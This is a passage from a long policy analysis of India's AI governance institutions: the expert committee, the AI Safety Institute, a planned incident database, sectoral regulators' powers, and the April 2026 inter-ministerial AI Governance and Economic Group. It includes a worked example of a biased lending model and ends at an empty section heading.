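MeitY blamed its late consultation paper on advances in AI models, which also fall within the TPEC's remit. Hindustan Times connected the delay with worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The first job the drafting committee gave the experts is close to explaining quickly what new models can do and which parts of a draft policy need to change as a result.

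India probably needs written advice most on diplomacy. In October a parliamentary committee said it was surprised that the country had no single written strategy linking technology with foreign policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel asks for a public tech strategy* (2026). The TPEC has no diplomat. The AIGEG, which it briefs on diplomacy, does not include the foreign ministry, although that ministry conducts most of India's diplomacy and was a suggested member of the AIGG.

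### Is the committee independent?

Krishnan chairs the TPEC and is also the "member convener" of the AIGEG. He reports to the IT minister, who chairs the AIGEG. Neither the Guidelines nor press accounts of the white paper mention the Secretary as the TPEC's chair. The drafting committee had wanted the ministry to set up the TPEC and welcomed current officials as members, but did not specify who would lead it.

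This arrangement could weaken advice that is critical of MeitY. For example, the synthetic content rules MeitY issued in February 2026 require large social media companies to check users' declarations by technical means. Suppose the two professors concluded that no available tool could do this reliably. They could tell Krishnan, whose ministry wrote the rules, but the memorandum does not provide for a dissenting opinion or for any way to reach the AIGEG except through him.

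MeitY's two jobs under the Guidelines, promoting AI and guiding its regulation, can also conflict. Some officials already doubted that MeitY had the balance right. Carnegie Endowment (2024) quoted one who had helped to frame India's AI policy and thought that the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks. An expert committee with an outside chair would find it easier to put that criticism to ministers.

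The other objection is that industry associations hold three of the six seats, and their members would bear much of the cost of new rules. Nasscom has already opposed the compulsory licence that a government committee proposed for copyrighted training material. If the TPEC discussed copyright as a regulatory gap, Nasscom would take part in the discussion without publishers or authors present. DSCI adds security expertise, but Nasscom founded it, so it is hardly independent on most questions about software companies.

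DAU and RegHorizon (2025) raised this concern in their comments on the government's draft report. They warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests it is supposed to control, and feared that AI projects run by government or large technology companies would get preferential treatment. They suggested considering an oversight body with representatives from universities, industry and civil society. The TPEC has members from universities and industry but none from consumer groups, trade unions or digital rights organisations.

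India has left civil society groups off an advisory committee before. The Cyber Regulations Advisory Committee, which advises the government under the Information Technology Act, at one point had 15 members from government, six from industry bodies, one from the technical and academic community and none from civil society.

Small companies may feel left out as well. ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology developers, welcomed the AIGEG in a July letter and said small businesses had to be included in the discussions. Nasscom's members include start-ups, but their interests can differ from those of large IT companies, particularly on the cost of compliance.

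There is still a good case for the arrangement. The MeitY Secretary can put the experts' advice on the AIGEG's agenda, whereas ministers may never read even an excellent report by professors with no official position. The Secretary can also act on some of the advice immediately. If the experts agreed that companies should report weaknesses in AI agents to CERT-In, he could ask the agency to draft a direction that week.

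The associations know things that officials and professors often do not, such as how many companies keep usable logs or how long it takes to replace a faulty model in a customer's system. Regular seats also let them make their case more openly than through private lobbying. A retired senior civil servant complained in ThePrint's *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026) that industry and universities had no permanent place on the AIGEG and that occasional consultation was a poor substitute. The TPEC partly addresses that complaint, but its role is only advisory.

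A committee's membership also does not determine what it will recommend. In 2023 India's corporate affairs ministry set up a 16-member panel on digital competition law. Chitravanshi and Lele report in *MCA likely to include tech experts in digital competition law panel* that many of the panel's lawyers represented large technology companies, and that start-ups complained it favoured those companies. A year later the panel nonetheless recommended a new law to restrain the largest digital firms, which opposed it.

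These arguments are reasons to involve the Secretary and the industry, but the Secretary need not chair the committee, nor must the associations hold half the seats. Krishnan could still attend every meeting under an outside chair. MeitY could keep the associations and add a lawyer, a security specialist and someone from a consumer group. This would fill the main gaps in expertise and keep the committee small, at nine members.

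### Rules on publication and conflicts of interest

The memorandum does not require the TPEC to publish its advice or minutes, or members to declare their interests or leave the room when a matter affects their employer. It also does not specify how often the committee should meet or how long members serve. The chair of the 2023 competition panel could bring in extra members, as Chitravanshi and Lele noted, but the TPEC's memorandum gives its chair no such power. MeitY would probably have to issue a new memorandum to appoint a lawyer as a full member.

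General rules fill part of the gap. Civil service conduct rules apply to Krishnan but not to the associations' representatives. Section 4 of the Right to Information Act 2005 requires ministries to list their advisory committees and state whether the public can attend the meetings or see the minutes. A ministry can comply by stating that the public can do neither. Citizens may also request the TPEC's advice under the act, but MeitY could withhold material covered by the exemptions for cabinet papers, national security and commercial secrets.

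Written rules would be easy to add. After the AIGEG has considered each briefing, MeitY could publish it without sensitive security details, along with members' declarations of interest. The European Union already requires such declarations from the scientific panel that advises on its AI law.

For now, parliament is the most likely source of outside scrutiny. Its Standing Committee on Information Technology plans to review 17 subjects in 2026–27, including AI safety, deepfakes and cybersecurity, according to Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026). The committee publishes its reports and can question MeitY officials, so it could ask Krishnan how often the TPEC has met and what it has advised.

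## Who tests, records, regulates and enforces

Neither the AIGG nor the TPEC would have tested a model, collected reports of failures or fined anyone. The committee that drafted the *India AI Governance Guidelines* left this work to a new AI Safety Institute (AISI), a national database of AI incidents, and the ministries, regulators and standards bodies that India already had. Their powers vary widely:

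| Body | Task | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Test AI systems, draft standards, write risk reports | None |
| National AI incident database (planned) | Collect and analyse reports of harm | None; reporting would be voluntary |
| MeitY | Lead the government's work on AI; write rules for online platforms | Makes rules under the Information Technology Act and the data protection act |
| CERT-In | Collect reports of cyber incidents and help to contain them | Issues binding directions; ignoring them is a crime |
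| Reserve Bank of India | Supervise banks and other lenders | Inspects, issues binding directions and imposes fines |
| SEBI | Supervise the securities market | Inspects, makes regulations and imposes fines |
| Data Protection Board | Investigate breaches of personal data | Fines of up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion), from May 2027 |
| Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) and Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) | Write technical standards | None, unless the government or a regulator makes a standard compulsory |

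The AISI would work only on AI and could not give orders to companies. The Reserve Bank can halt part of a bank's business, but few of its binding rules mention AI.

### The AI Safety Institute

The drafting committee suggested ten functions for the AISI. The institute would test systems for risks, advise companies, train officials and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. It would also draft standards, and the metrics and tests for checking whether products meet them. In the white paper, the PSA's office made the AISI the main centre for testing AI systems "deployed across sectors", according to New Kerala, and expected it to write compliance reviews and risk reports.

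The AISI has a "hub-and-spoke" structure. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) explains that the IndiaAI Mission incubates the hub, and that universities and companies join it and take on projects. The government therefore doesn't have to hire enough specialists to staff a large laboratory. But a university may need a year or more to finish a research project, while a regulator that suspects a model of causing harm may want it tested within days.

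Official accounts disagree on whether the AISI exists yet. In his foreword to the Guidelines, Krishnan wrote that the IndiaAI Mission had instituted it, and IndiaAI also describes it as established. PIB's February 2026 explainer grouped it with the AIGG and the TPEC, neither of which existed yet. A few months later the mission was still looking for a director for the AISI. The job advertisement, IndiaAI's *Director* (2026), offered a contract post in New Delhi and had a deadline of 2 June. The director would finalise the institute's scope of work and recruit its researchers, engineers and policy specialists.

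On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said it would add more projects after the "formal constitution" of the AISI, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A week earlier the Hindustan Times had published an opinion piece, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). IndiaAI does not appear to have announced a director or published staff numbers. For now, the AISI is best understood as a research programme that has not yet become a testing organisation.

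Shrivastava counted 13 research projects under the mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, had mentioned eight in March. A second round, which opened in December 2024, selected five from more than 400 proposals, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. These five cover subjects such as deepfake detection, bias auditing and security testing for generative AI.

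At the same October event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or cases. Foreign benchmarks can miss Indian problems. For example, an American test might check whether a model treats Black and white applicants alike, but not whether it reacts to surnames that reveal caste. The drafting committee had similarly asked for representative "evaluation datasets" for judging fairness in India.

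Even a fully staffed AISI would depend on companies cooperating voluntarily, because no law requires them to hand over a model for testing or to act on the results. According to the advertisement, the director is to place risks before "the competent authority for appropriate action", so someone else would decide what to do about them.

### The national incident database

The drafting committee wanted the database because India has little evidence of how AI harms people there. Policymakers would use it to learn which harms are common, when they occur and what causes them, and would then base a risk classification for India on those findings.

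The design is federated, so a central system can search many local databases without replacing them. A sectoral regulator or another authorised body would run each local database. If officials wanted to know how often fraud had involved cloned voices, the central system would query the databases for banking, telecoms and other sectors, and combine the answers. This works only if every database records the same facts in the same format. TEC has published a draft standard for this, covering telecoms and critical digital infrastructure.

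Companies, public bodies, regulators and individuals could submit reports to the database. Organisations would report in confidence and "without the threat of penalties". The committee kept the database separate from complaints procedures, so a person who wanted a decision reversed would still have to complain to the company responsible.

The committee gave two definitions of an incident. The main text cites the OECD's, under which an AI system must have led to a harm, while the glossary also includes malfunctions that could cause harm. A hospital would have to report an AI system's dosage error that a nurse caught in time only under the glossary's definition. Near misses are usually far more common than accidents and can reveal the same faults, so the broader definition would probably make the database more useful.

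The action plan schedules the database's preparation for the short term and its launch for the medium term, but gives no dates. There is no public sign that the database has begun to accept reports. The government has also worked on incident reporting guidelines for sectors such as telecoms and power, with a central database to classify failures, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. Telecoms may well come first, since Agarwal, a telecoms department official who sat on the drafting committee, co-wrote *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), which examines how India could add such reporting to its telecoms law.

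### Ministries, regulators and standards bodies

MeitY can make binding rules for online platforms, but its advisories, like the one it issued in March 2024, do not have the same force. MeitY released a draft amendment in March 2026 and revised it in April. The amendment would require platforms to follow MeitY's written advisories, codes and guidelines or risk losing their immunity for what users post, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). Each advisory would have to state its legal basis and which platforms it covers. The amendment was still a draft on 1 July.

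CERT-In deals with security, so its reporting rule covers a stolen database but not a model that works as designed and treats people unfairly. In May 2026 it published a non-binding blueprint on AI-assisted attacks, which advises organisations to fix critical flaws within hours and keep an inventory of their AI systems.

The two main financial regulators treat AI differently. In February 2025 SEBI amended its regulations to make the firms it supervises responsible for any AI tool they use, including tools bought from other companies. The firms are liable to investors for the consequences of relying on a tool's output. The Reserve Bank has a much more detailed document, the August 2025 report of its committee on responsible AI, known as FREE-AI. It contains 26 recommendations, including AI policies approved by each bank's board and a tiered system for reporting AI failures such as bias. But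 AZB & Partners still classed the report as guidance in July 2026, so banks, as lenders, don't have the explicit legal duty concerning AI that stockbrokers have.

The Competition Commission has also kept to voluntary measures. In March 2026 it advised companies to audit their own AI systems for effects on competition. An audit might check, for example, whether pricing software keeps rivals' prices aligned.

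Standards bodies turn general aims into measurable criteria. A regulator may tell lenders to be fair, but a tester needs to know which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable. BIS, the national standards body, has published or adopted 26 standards on AI and data, all taken from international standards, and is developing five more. TEC, part of the telecoms department, has issued a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

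### A lending model that discriminates and leaks

Suppose a private bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company. The model rejects an unusually high share of applicants from six districts. It also has a security fault that sometimes causes the bank's app to show another applicant's salary and account number to people who ask why they were refused.

The bank would probably hear about the leak quickly, because someone who sees a stranger's salary is likely to complain. The rejections are harder to notice. The Reserve Bank requires lenders to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal in writing, but each applicant sees only one letter, which may just cite a low score. Finding the pattern requires comparing thousands of decisions by district, and only the bank and perhaps its supplier have the data. A branch manager might become suspicious months later, after seeing the model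 reject one reliable customer after another.

The bank's reporting duties are just as uneven:

| What the bank would report | To whom | Deadline | Compulsory now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak | CERT-In | Six hours after noticing it or hearing of it | Yes |
| The leak | Reserve Bank | Two to six hours after detecting it | Yes |
| The leak | Data Protection Board | Without delay, with full details within 72 hours | No, from May 2027 |
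| The leak | The applicants affected | Without delay | No, from May 2027 |
| The pattern of rejections | Reserve Bank | None | No |
| Either problem | National AI incident database | None | No, and the database is not running |

If the first customer complained at 9 am, the bank would have until 3 pm to inform CERT-In. It could easily miss that deadline if the complaint sat in a customer service queue.

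The table has later dates because the data protection act takes effect in stages. In November 2025 the government brought into force the sections that create the Data Protection Board, and gave companies 18 months to prepare for most of the others. The main duties on consent, security and breach notification and the Board's power to investigate a breach therefore begin in May 2027. Vaishnaw said at the time that he hoped to shorten the wait.

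#### Who would test the model

The bank would have to find the security fault itself or hire an auditor, and CERT-In keeps a list of approved ones. To test for bias, a statistician would compare applicants with similar incomes and repayment records in different districts, and change only the district in some applications to see whether the score moved. If it did, the bank would have to work out whether people in those districts default more often or whether the model had learned from years in which the bank hardly lent there.

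No Indian rule specifically requires this comparison. In August 2024 the Reserve Bank proposed that lenders validate their credit models before using them, which would expose a model that predicts badly. But a model can predict defaults accurately and still treat a district's most reliable borrowers unfairly. The Reserve Bank's inspectors could demand the bank's records and examine its decisions. The AISI could help with the method, and one of its bias-auditing projects might supply a tool, but the AISI could test the model only if the bank or the Reserve Bank invited it.

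#### Who could order a remedy or a fine

The Reserve Bank has the strongest powers. Under section 35A of the Banking Regulation Act, it can direct a bank to stop using the model. In April 2024 it used this section to bar Kotak Mahindra Bank from taking on new customers online and issuing new credit cards, because of weaknesses in the bank's IT systems. It can also fine a bank up to ₹1 crore (₹10 million), or twice the amount involved if that is higher, but a ban on new business would hurt a large bank much more.

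CERT-In can direct the bank to provide information and take steps to contain the leak, but it cannot fine the bank for the leak. If the bank ignored the direction, a court could fine those responsible up to ₹1 crore or imprison them for up to a year.

From May 2027 the Data Protection Board will be able to impose fines of up to ₹250 crore for poor security and ₹200 crore for failing to report a breach. Until then, Section 43A of the Information Technology Act lets applicants claim compensation from a company whose negligence with sensitive data, including bank account details, caused them a loss. The data protection act will repeal that section. Fines under the new act go to the government, so applicants whose salaries the bank exposed will get less help, even though the bank will face heavier penalties.

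A rejected applicant has even fewer options. The Reserve Bank's ombudsman scheme does not cover complaints about a bank's commercial judgement, and the bank would describe a refusal to lend as exactly that. An applicant rejected by a state-owned bank could invoke the constitution's guarantee of equality in court, but that guarantee does not generally bind private banks.

#### What the experts and the coordinating body would hear

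The TPEC could learn of the leak fairly easily, because CERT-In belongs to MeitY and MeitY's Secretary chairs the committee. It would have to learn of the rejections from the Reserve Bank, which has no duty to pass on what its inspectors find. The Reserve Bank would have had a seat on the AIGG as proposed, but the body that the government set up in April 2026 has no regulators as members.

A single bank's faulty model would seldom justify the coordinating body's time. It would if, for instance, four lenders and an insurer had bought the same model, since each regulator might know only about its own firms and regard the problem as minor. The incident database is the part of the plan most likely to connect such reports, which the AISI would then turn into a risk assessment for the TPEC. Neither is working yet, so connecting the reports depends on officials happening to share information or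 a journalist noticing the link.

### Overlaps and gaps

The bank must already report the leak to two authorities, CERT-In and the Reserve Bank, and from 2027 it will have to report to a third. In the first few hours, its security staff have to fill in a separate form for each authority while trying to stop the leak. A shared form would help, and getting the authorities to agree on one is a modest task that suits a coordinating body.

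The regulators' roles overlap in a more difficult way when the bank tests its model for bias. The bank needs to know or estimate applicants' caste to find out whether the model disadvantages people from certain castes. The Reserve Bank would have good reason to want the test, since it forbids lenders to discriminate by caste, sex or religion. The Data Protection Board might object that applicants gave their data to get a loan and did not agree to this use. Both concerns would be reasonable, and the bank would need a joint answer from the two regulators before it started testing. The Guidelines call for both bias audits and data minimisation but do not explain how a company should reconcile them.

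The Reserve Bank clearly has authority over the bank that rejected the applicants, but its rule against discrimination does not mention where applicants live. Where communities live apart, district can indicate caste or religion, so a model can reproduce old prejudices without data on either. The drafting committee's list of harms and applicable laws includes biased hiring tools but not biased lending. The Reserve Bank could fill this gap with a short direction, without a new act.

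Suppose the software company also sells its scores to a property website, which uses them to screen tenants. Tenants from the six districts would find it harder to rent a flat, and no sectoral regulator oversees how private landlords choose tenants. The Data Protection Board could eventually ask whether the website had permission to use the data, but it would have no obvious power over an unfair refusal based on data the tenant had agreed to share. India relies on each field's regulator to govern AI, which works poorly in fields that have no regulator.

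New legislation might deal with this. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), Vaishnaw said on 23 October that the risks of AI now warranted a law and named banking, finance and insurance among the sectors adopting AI quickly. He did not propose any duties for those sectors. Two weeks earlier he had said that the consultation paper's main concerns were AI safety and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). A law with that focus might not help the bank's applicants or the tenants.

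### Should reporting be compulsory?

The drafting committee favoured voluntary reporting because it wanted to find and reduce harm, and thought companies would be more candid if a report could not lead to a fine. It also expected voluntary measures to produce the evidence for binding rules later.

Aviation supports the first part of this argument. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it has received well over a million reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. But pilots have a strong reason to use the system, because they would otherwise risk a fine or a suspended licence. The bank in the example would gain much less from immunity, since no rule clearly penalises it for rejecting applicants from six districts. American aircraft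 operators must also report accidents, so the voluntary system supplements compulsory reporting.

Ravindran, who chaired the drafting committee, called for mandatory incident reporting in a paper published a month before the Guidelines. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) would require reports from developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems, and from organisations that use AI in their daily work. Its federated database would also include voluntary reports from citizens and companies, and cases collected automatically from news articles, court documents and foreign databases. An independent ombudsman would supervise the database, and sectoral regulators could fine those responsible or have a dangerous system shut down. The committee kept the federated database but dropped the ombudsman and the duty to report.

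Part of that proposal is probably too broad. If every organisation using AI had to report every incident, a small shop would need a procedure for its chatbot's mistakes, and the few specialists would spend their time sorting trivial reports. The burden would be heaviest for companies without compliance staff. News articles are easy to collect, but they would mostly cover incidents in places where journalists work and harms that victims can see.

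Still, the objection to a purely voluntary system is stronger than the committee acknowledged. If few companies report incidents, officials may take the low count as evidence that binding rules are unnecessary. The bank would have to report its leak to the authorities, but they might never learn of its unfair rejections. An official who relied on those reports would conclude that the main problem with AI in banking was security.

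The federated design also makes honest reporting less likely. The Reserve Bank might run the local database for banking, and a bank would hesitate to report its mistakes to the authority that can stop it from taking new customers, even if the database's rules promised protection. American officials had the same problem with pilots, so pilots' reports go to NASA instead of the regulator. The AISI could receive the reports in India because it has no power to punish anyone, although banks would want a firm guarantee that MeitY would not pass them on.

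A sensible compromise would require regulated companies to report serious harm to their own regulator in confidence, and let anyone report near misses to the AISI without penalty. The tiered reporting system proposed by the Reserve Bank's FREE-AI committee already covers much of the mandatory reporting, and the committee also recommended tolerance for a bank's first or one-off AI mistake. The Reserve Bank could require banks to report serious harm under its existing powers, without waiting for the national database or MeitY's delayed consultation paper.

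## The AI Governance and Economic Group set up in April 2026

The government created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) on 13 April 2026 and announced it three days later. Officials called it the "apex inter-ministerial body" for AI governance, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. They said it gave formal effect to recommendations in the Guidelines and the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy.

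It did so only in part. Most of the AIGEG's tasks come from those documents, but its chair is different from the one proposed for the AIGG, and its members include no regulators. It also combines two bodies that the Survey proposed keeping separate.

### The Economic Survey's AI Economic Council

The Chief Economic Adviser's office, which writes the Economic Survey, published the 2025-26 edition in late January 2026, days after the white paper. The Survey's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* welcomed the AIGG but also called for an AI Economic Council, "separate from the Governance Council".

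The council's most urgent job would be to influence how fast India adopts AI. If companies automate work faster than the economy creates new jobs, output may rise while the people they replace stay unemployed. But if the government holds companies back to protect jobs, those companies may become too unproductive to compete. The economists thought this dilemma was especially serious for India because it has a very large workforce and limited safety nets.

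Their evidence that AI is already changing employment was tentative. They studied employment in American professional, business and information services from 2016 to 2025, and found that after December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, the same economic growth came with a smaller rise in these jobs than before. They found no such change in the rest of the private sector. This helps rule out causes that affected the whole economy, but not causes specific to these industries, such as the slump in technology hiring after the pandemic. The economists cautioned that they had not shown that AI caused the change.

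They understated the findings of another study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). It reported a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they cited it as finding only a minor difference in job prospects between occupations with high and low exposure. India's call centres and software companies recruit many people aged 22 to 25.

### Nine tasks from two documents

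MeitY gave the AIGEG nine terms of reference:

| Task | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sectoral regulators | Guidelines |
| Review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines so that firms comply with the law | Guidelines |
| Oversee national initiatives on AI governance | Guidelines |
| Promote responsible innovation and beneficial uses of AI | Guidelines |
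| Study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need to amend laws | Guidelines |
| Develop and oversee India's position and strategy on AI governance | Neither the committee's main list nor the Survey's plan for its council |
| Draw up a roadmap for using AI over the next decade, with the jobs and places it will affect | Economic Survey |
| Sort AI uses into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" | Economic Survey |
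| Assess effects on the labour market in advance and plan for them | Economic Survey |

The first five repeat the drafting committee's wording almost exactly. The last three are close to the Survey, but MeitY left the Survey's most demanding ideas out of the memorandum. The economists had wanted every major AI deployment or policy proposal to show a credible path to a net social and economic benefit, as well as strict limits on surveillance, the monitoring of workers and opaque decisions. MeitY also shortened the list of labour conditions that the group must consider. The list still includes informal work and differences in skill and between regions, but not the limited safety nets.

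The roadmap would need information that the AIGEG has no power to obtain. The economists wanted companies to register AI products and publish transparency reports so that officials could see how quickly AI was spreading, but MeitY adopted neither proposal. A call centre operator planning to replace 5,000 agents with a chatbot would therefore have no duty to tell the group, and would have reason not to until it had told its staff.

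Merging the two bodies makes some decisions easier, because the same people can consider whether a chatbot is lawful and whether it will put call centre agents out of work. But the AIGEG now has to both promote AI and decide when to delay it. A separate economic council could have argued publicly for caution while the other council argued for speed. Members of a single group settle that disagreement in private, so call centre workers may never learn that anyone argued for a delay.

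### How "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" would work

The AIGEG is to sort AI uses by how ready India is for them. It has to consider whether suitable data exist, people have the necessary skills, the legal framework is adequate and the labour market can adjust. The memorandum does not include a scoring method or examples.

Schools are a useful illustration, since the Survey's economists saw great potential in AI that helps teachers and serious harm in AI that does pupils' thinking for them. The group might judge three uses like this:

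| Use in schools | Data | Skills | Law | Labour | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating worksheets, which a teacher then checks | Good for the larger languages | Little training needed | Few obstacles | Saves teachers time | Deploy |
| Analysing classroom activity to find pupils who are falling behind | Small trials only | Head teachers must learn to interpret the results | Main duties on personal data start in May 2027 | Teachers keep their jobs but work under closer watch | Pilot |
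| Marking school-leaving exams with no human examiner | Patchy across languages and subjects | Exam boards would need specialists | No settled way to challenge an AI's mark | Examiners lose paid work | Defer |

The second row resembles a real trial. Three schools in Pimpri-Chinchwad, an industrial city near Pune, are using AI to monitor learning in 18 classrooms. The economists reported that pupils were more engaged and that teachers were more focused because they were more accountable. But results from so few city classrooms cannot show whether the system would work in a village school with unreliable power, so a larger pilot would be a reasonable next step.

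The method's weakness is that an application can be ready to deploy and still cause harm. For example, the data for a chatbot that writes pupils' essays already exist, no one needs training to use it, no law forbids it and it puts hardly any teachers out of work. The four criteria would place it under "deploy", although it is exactly what the economists were worried about. The group would need a fifth criterion for harm to the people affected. The words "such as" in the memorandum let the group add categories, but not criteria.

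It is also unclear what a label would do. State governments run most of India's public schools, and a "defer" label from the group in Delhi would not stop a state or a private school from buying an exam-marking system. Many pupils already use chatbots at home and could continue to do so whatever category the group chooses.

The labels would matter more if they determined funding. Senior officials told Aryan in April that the AIGEG was expected to direct most funding to a small number of uses in health care, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months. Under that policy, a company could expect public contracts for a "deploy" product but not for a "defer" product. This would be a real incentive, but it would also give companies a strong reason to lobby over their category, so the group would need to publish its reasoning.

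### What the memorandum leaves out

The memorandum sets no meeting schedule, quorum, budget or voting rule, and no deadline for any of the nine tasks. It does not require the group to publish anything or report to parliament. The MeitY Secretary is "member convener", so presumably calls the meetings and prepares the agenda.

Some of these gaps are harmless. A voting rule might never matter, because Indian officials usually seek consensus in committees of this kind and the chair sums up at the end. With two ministers present, a secretary would probably hesitate to force a vote anyway.

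The lack of staff is more serious. Working out which jobs AI will affect in which districts takes surveys and economists, and ten senior people cannot do it alongside their other duties. The AIGEG could borrow analysts from the Chief Economic Adviser or NITI Aayog. But the memorandum does not include the technical secretariat that the PSA's subcommittee suggested in January 2025, so every request for help will compete with those analysts' regular work.

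Secrecy would also defeat the purpose of some of the group's tasks. A ten-year roadmap is of little use to a college planning its courses if only the group's members can read it. The same is true of a list of jobs at risk, because the people who most need it are workers deciding whether to retrain.

### Who gained a seat and who lost one

The AIGEG has ten posts. Comparing them with the suggested membership of the AIGG shows how much the government changed:

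| Person or body | Proposed AIGG | AIGEG |
|---|---|---|
| IT minister | Not listed | Chair |
| Junior IT minister | Not listed | Vice-chair |
| Principal Scientific Adviser | Chair | Member |
| MeitY | Member | Secretary, as member convener |
| Department of Telecommunications | Member | Secretary |
| Department of Science and Technology | Member | Secretary |
| NITI Aayog | Member | Chief executive |
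| Ministry of Home Affairs | Member | None |
| Ministry of External Affairs | Member | None |
| TRAI, Competition Commission, Data Protection Board, Reserve Bank, SEBI | Members | None |
| Indian Council of Medical Research, University Grants Commission | Members | None |
| Chief Economic Adviser | Not listed | Member |
| Department of Economic Affairs | Not listed | Secretary |
| National Security Council Secretariat | Not listed | One representative |

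Five of the 14 institutions that the drafting committee named remain in the group. Three of the ten posts belong to MeitY and its ministers. Two more belong to the finance ministry, because the Chief Economic Adviser works within the Department of Economic Affairs.

The new group adds the finance ministry, which was an odd omission from the AIGG and suits the new economic tasks. It drops the home ministry. The National Security Council Secretariat, which supports the prime minister's national security adviser, partly makes up for that loss because it can warn about threats such as foreign attacks on power grids. But the home ministry coordinates the response to online fraud across India's state police forces and knows much more about criminals who clone a relative's voice to ask for money.

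The foreign ministry's absence is hard to square with the sixth task, if "India's position" on AI governance includes its position in international negotiations.

The new tasks create other gaps in the group's membership. Three of the nine concern jobs, but the labour and skills ministries are not members. The health, agriculture and education ministries are also absent, although officials wanted to concentrate the money on those three fields. The retired civil servant who criticised the AIGEG in ThePrint singled out education and defence. He argued that a child who starts school today will enter a very different labour market in 2040, and that a group without the education ministry cannot prepare her for it.

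Adding all of these ministries would produce a committee of nearly twenty, too large for frank discussion. The group could instead invite them when it discusses their fields. The memorandum does not prevent this, but it also does not require the group to invite the education ministry when sorting AI uses in schools.

### A minister instead of an adviser in the chair

Vaishnaw has political authority that the PSA lacks. He attends cabinet and can order MeitY to act on a recommendation immediately. Rediff notes that he is also the minister for railways and for information and broadcasting, which helps with some issues that span his ministries. For example, rules on deepfakes affect social media platforms, which MeitY regulates, and online news publishers, which the broadcasting ministry oversees, so he can settle disagreements between the two ministries.

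Vaishnaw has authority only over his own portfolios. The telecoms secretary answers to the telecoms minister and the economic affairs secretary to the finance minister, and both ministers are his equals in cabinet. If either minister objected to a decision, it would have to go to a higher level.

The drawback of the change is that MeitY now coordinates a system in which it has the largest role. The PSA would have been a more neutral chair. If the telecoms department thought that MeitY's draft amendment on advisories intruded on telecoms law, its secretary would have to object in a meeting convened by the MeitY Secretary, under the minister responsible for the draft.

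The minister is probably the better choice, because a neutral chair whom nobody has to obey may achieve little. But the government could have kept more of the neutrality, without losing the minister's authority, by making the PSA vice-chair. The vice-chair is instead the junior minister from the same ministry, so an outsider would not normally take over when Vaishnaw is absent, which may be quite often because he holds three portfolios.

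ThePrint's critic proposes a Supreme AI Council under the prime minister, with power to set binding frameworks and arbitrate between ministries. The AIGEG would carry out the council's decisions and monitor compliance. He argues that a coordination committee cannot compel a reluctant ministry to restructure its training programmes or to cancel a purchase that would eliminate jobs. He is right about the group's powers, but he underrates its standing when he describes the convener as a joint secretary-level official. The memorandum makes the ministry's most senior civil servant the convener.

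A prime minister could settle a dispute between two ministers, but would struggle to find the time. India's prime minister also chairs the National Board for Wildlife, whose full board did not meet between 2012 and March 2025, while a standing committee under the environment minister handled routine business. A Supreme AI Council could easily go years without meeting too. It would make more sense to keep the AIGEG under a minister and give it a clear way to refer disputes it cannot resolve to the prime minister.

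### Why there are no regulators

Nadkarni noted in her April review that the omission of the regulators had led to public discussion and raised questions about how comprehensive the new structure was. The omission is also awkward for the group because its first task is to coordinate policy across "sectoral regulators".

The government does not appear to have explained its decision. The closest thing to an explanation is a line in IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, which presents the arrangement as letting individual regulators "retain their domain-specific roles". This addresses any fear that the AIGEG would take over the Reserve Bank's powers, but not the critics' concern that the group may make policy on banking or competition without hearing from the people who enforce the rules.

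A better defence of leaving regulators out is that they are supposed to be independent of ministers, and a regulator who regularly sits on a minister's committee may find it harder to rule against the government. The Competition Commission, for example, might have to investigate a company that the IndiaAI Mission supports. Departments can also represent some of the missing regulators. The telecoms department deals with TRAI and the Department of Economic Affairs with SEBI, and MeitY is responsible for the data protection act. In one respect the group's membership is stronger than the AIGG's design, which left out the ministry that can direct SEBI.

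The defence is weaker for the Competition Commission and the University Grants Commission, because their parent ministries are also absent. Nor does a department know everything its regulator knows. For example, SEBI's inspectors may notice that several brokers' chatbots are recommending the same risky shares months before anyone writes to the ministry.

Regulators were already acting on AI risks by June 2026. The Reserve Bank gave banks and other regulated firms until 30 June to complete a board-approved assessment of gaps in their defences against cyberattacks that use the most advanced AI, according to Nadkarni. The immediate worry was "Mythos-class" models, those comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws in software. A deputy governor said that the Reserve Bank and an inter-regulatory forum were discussing these models with the government. On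 24 June the Reserve Bank also published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI systems that lenders buy from other companies.

Some coordination is therefore taking place, apparently through other channels, which is good for banks. The AIGEG could still have helped by asking whether hospitals, power companies and telecoms operators needed to do the same exercise. They face the same attackers, and many have weaker security than a large bank.

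The simplest remedy would be to give regulators a standing invitation to attend only for items that concern their fields. This would protect their independence and keep the group small, and Vaishnaw could arrange it without changing the memorandum.

### What the group has done so far

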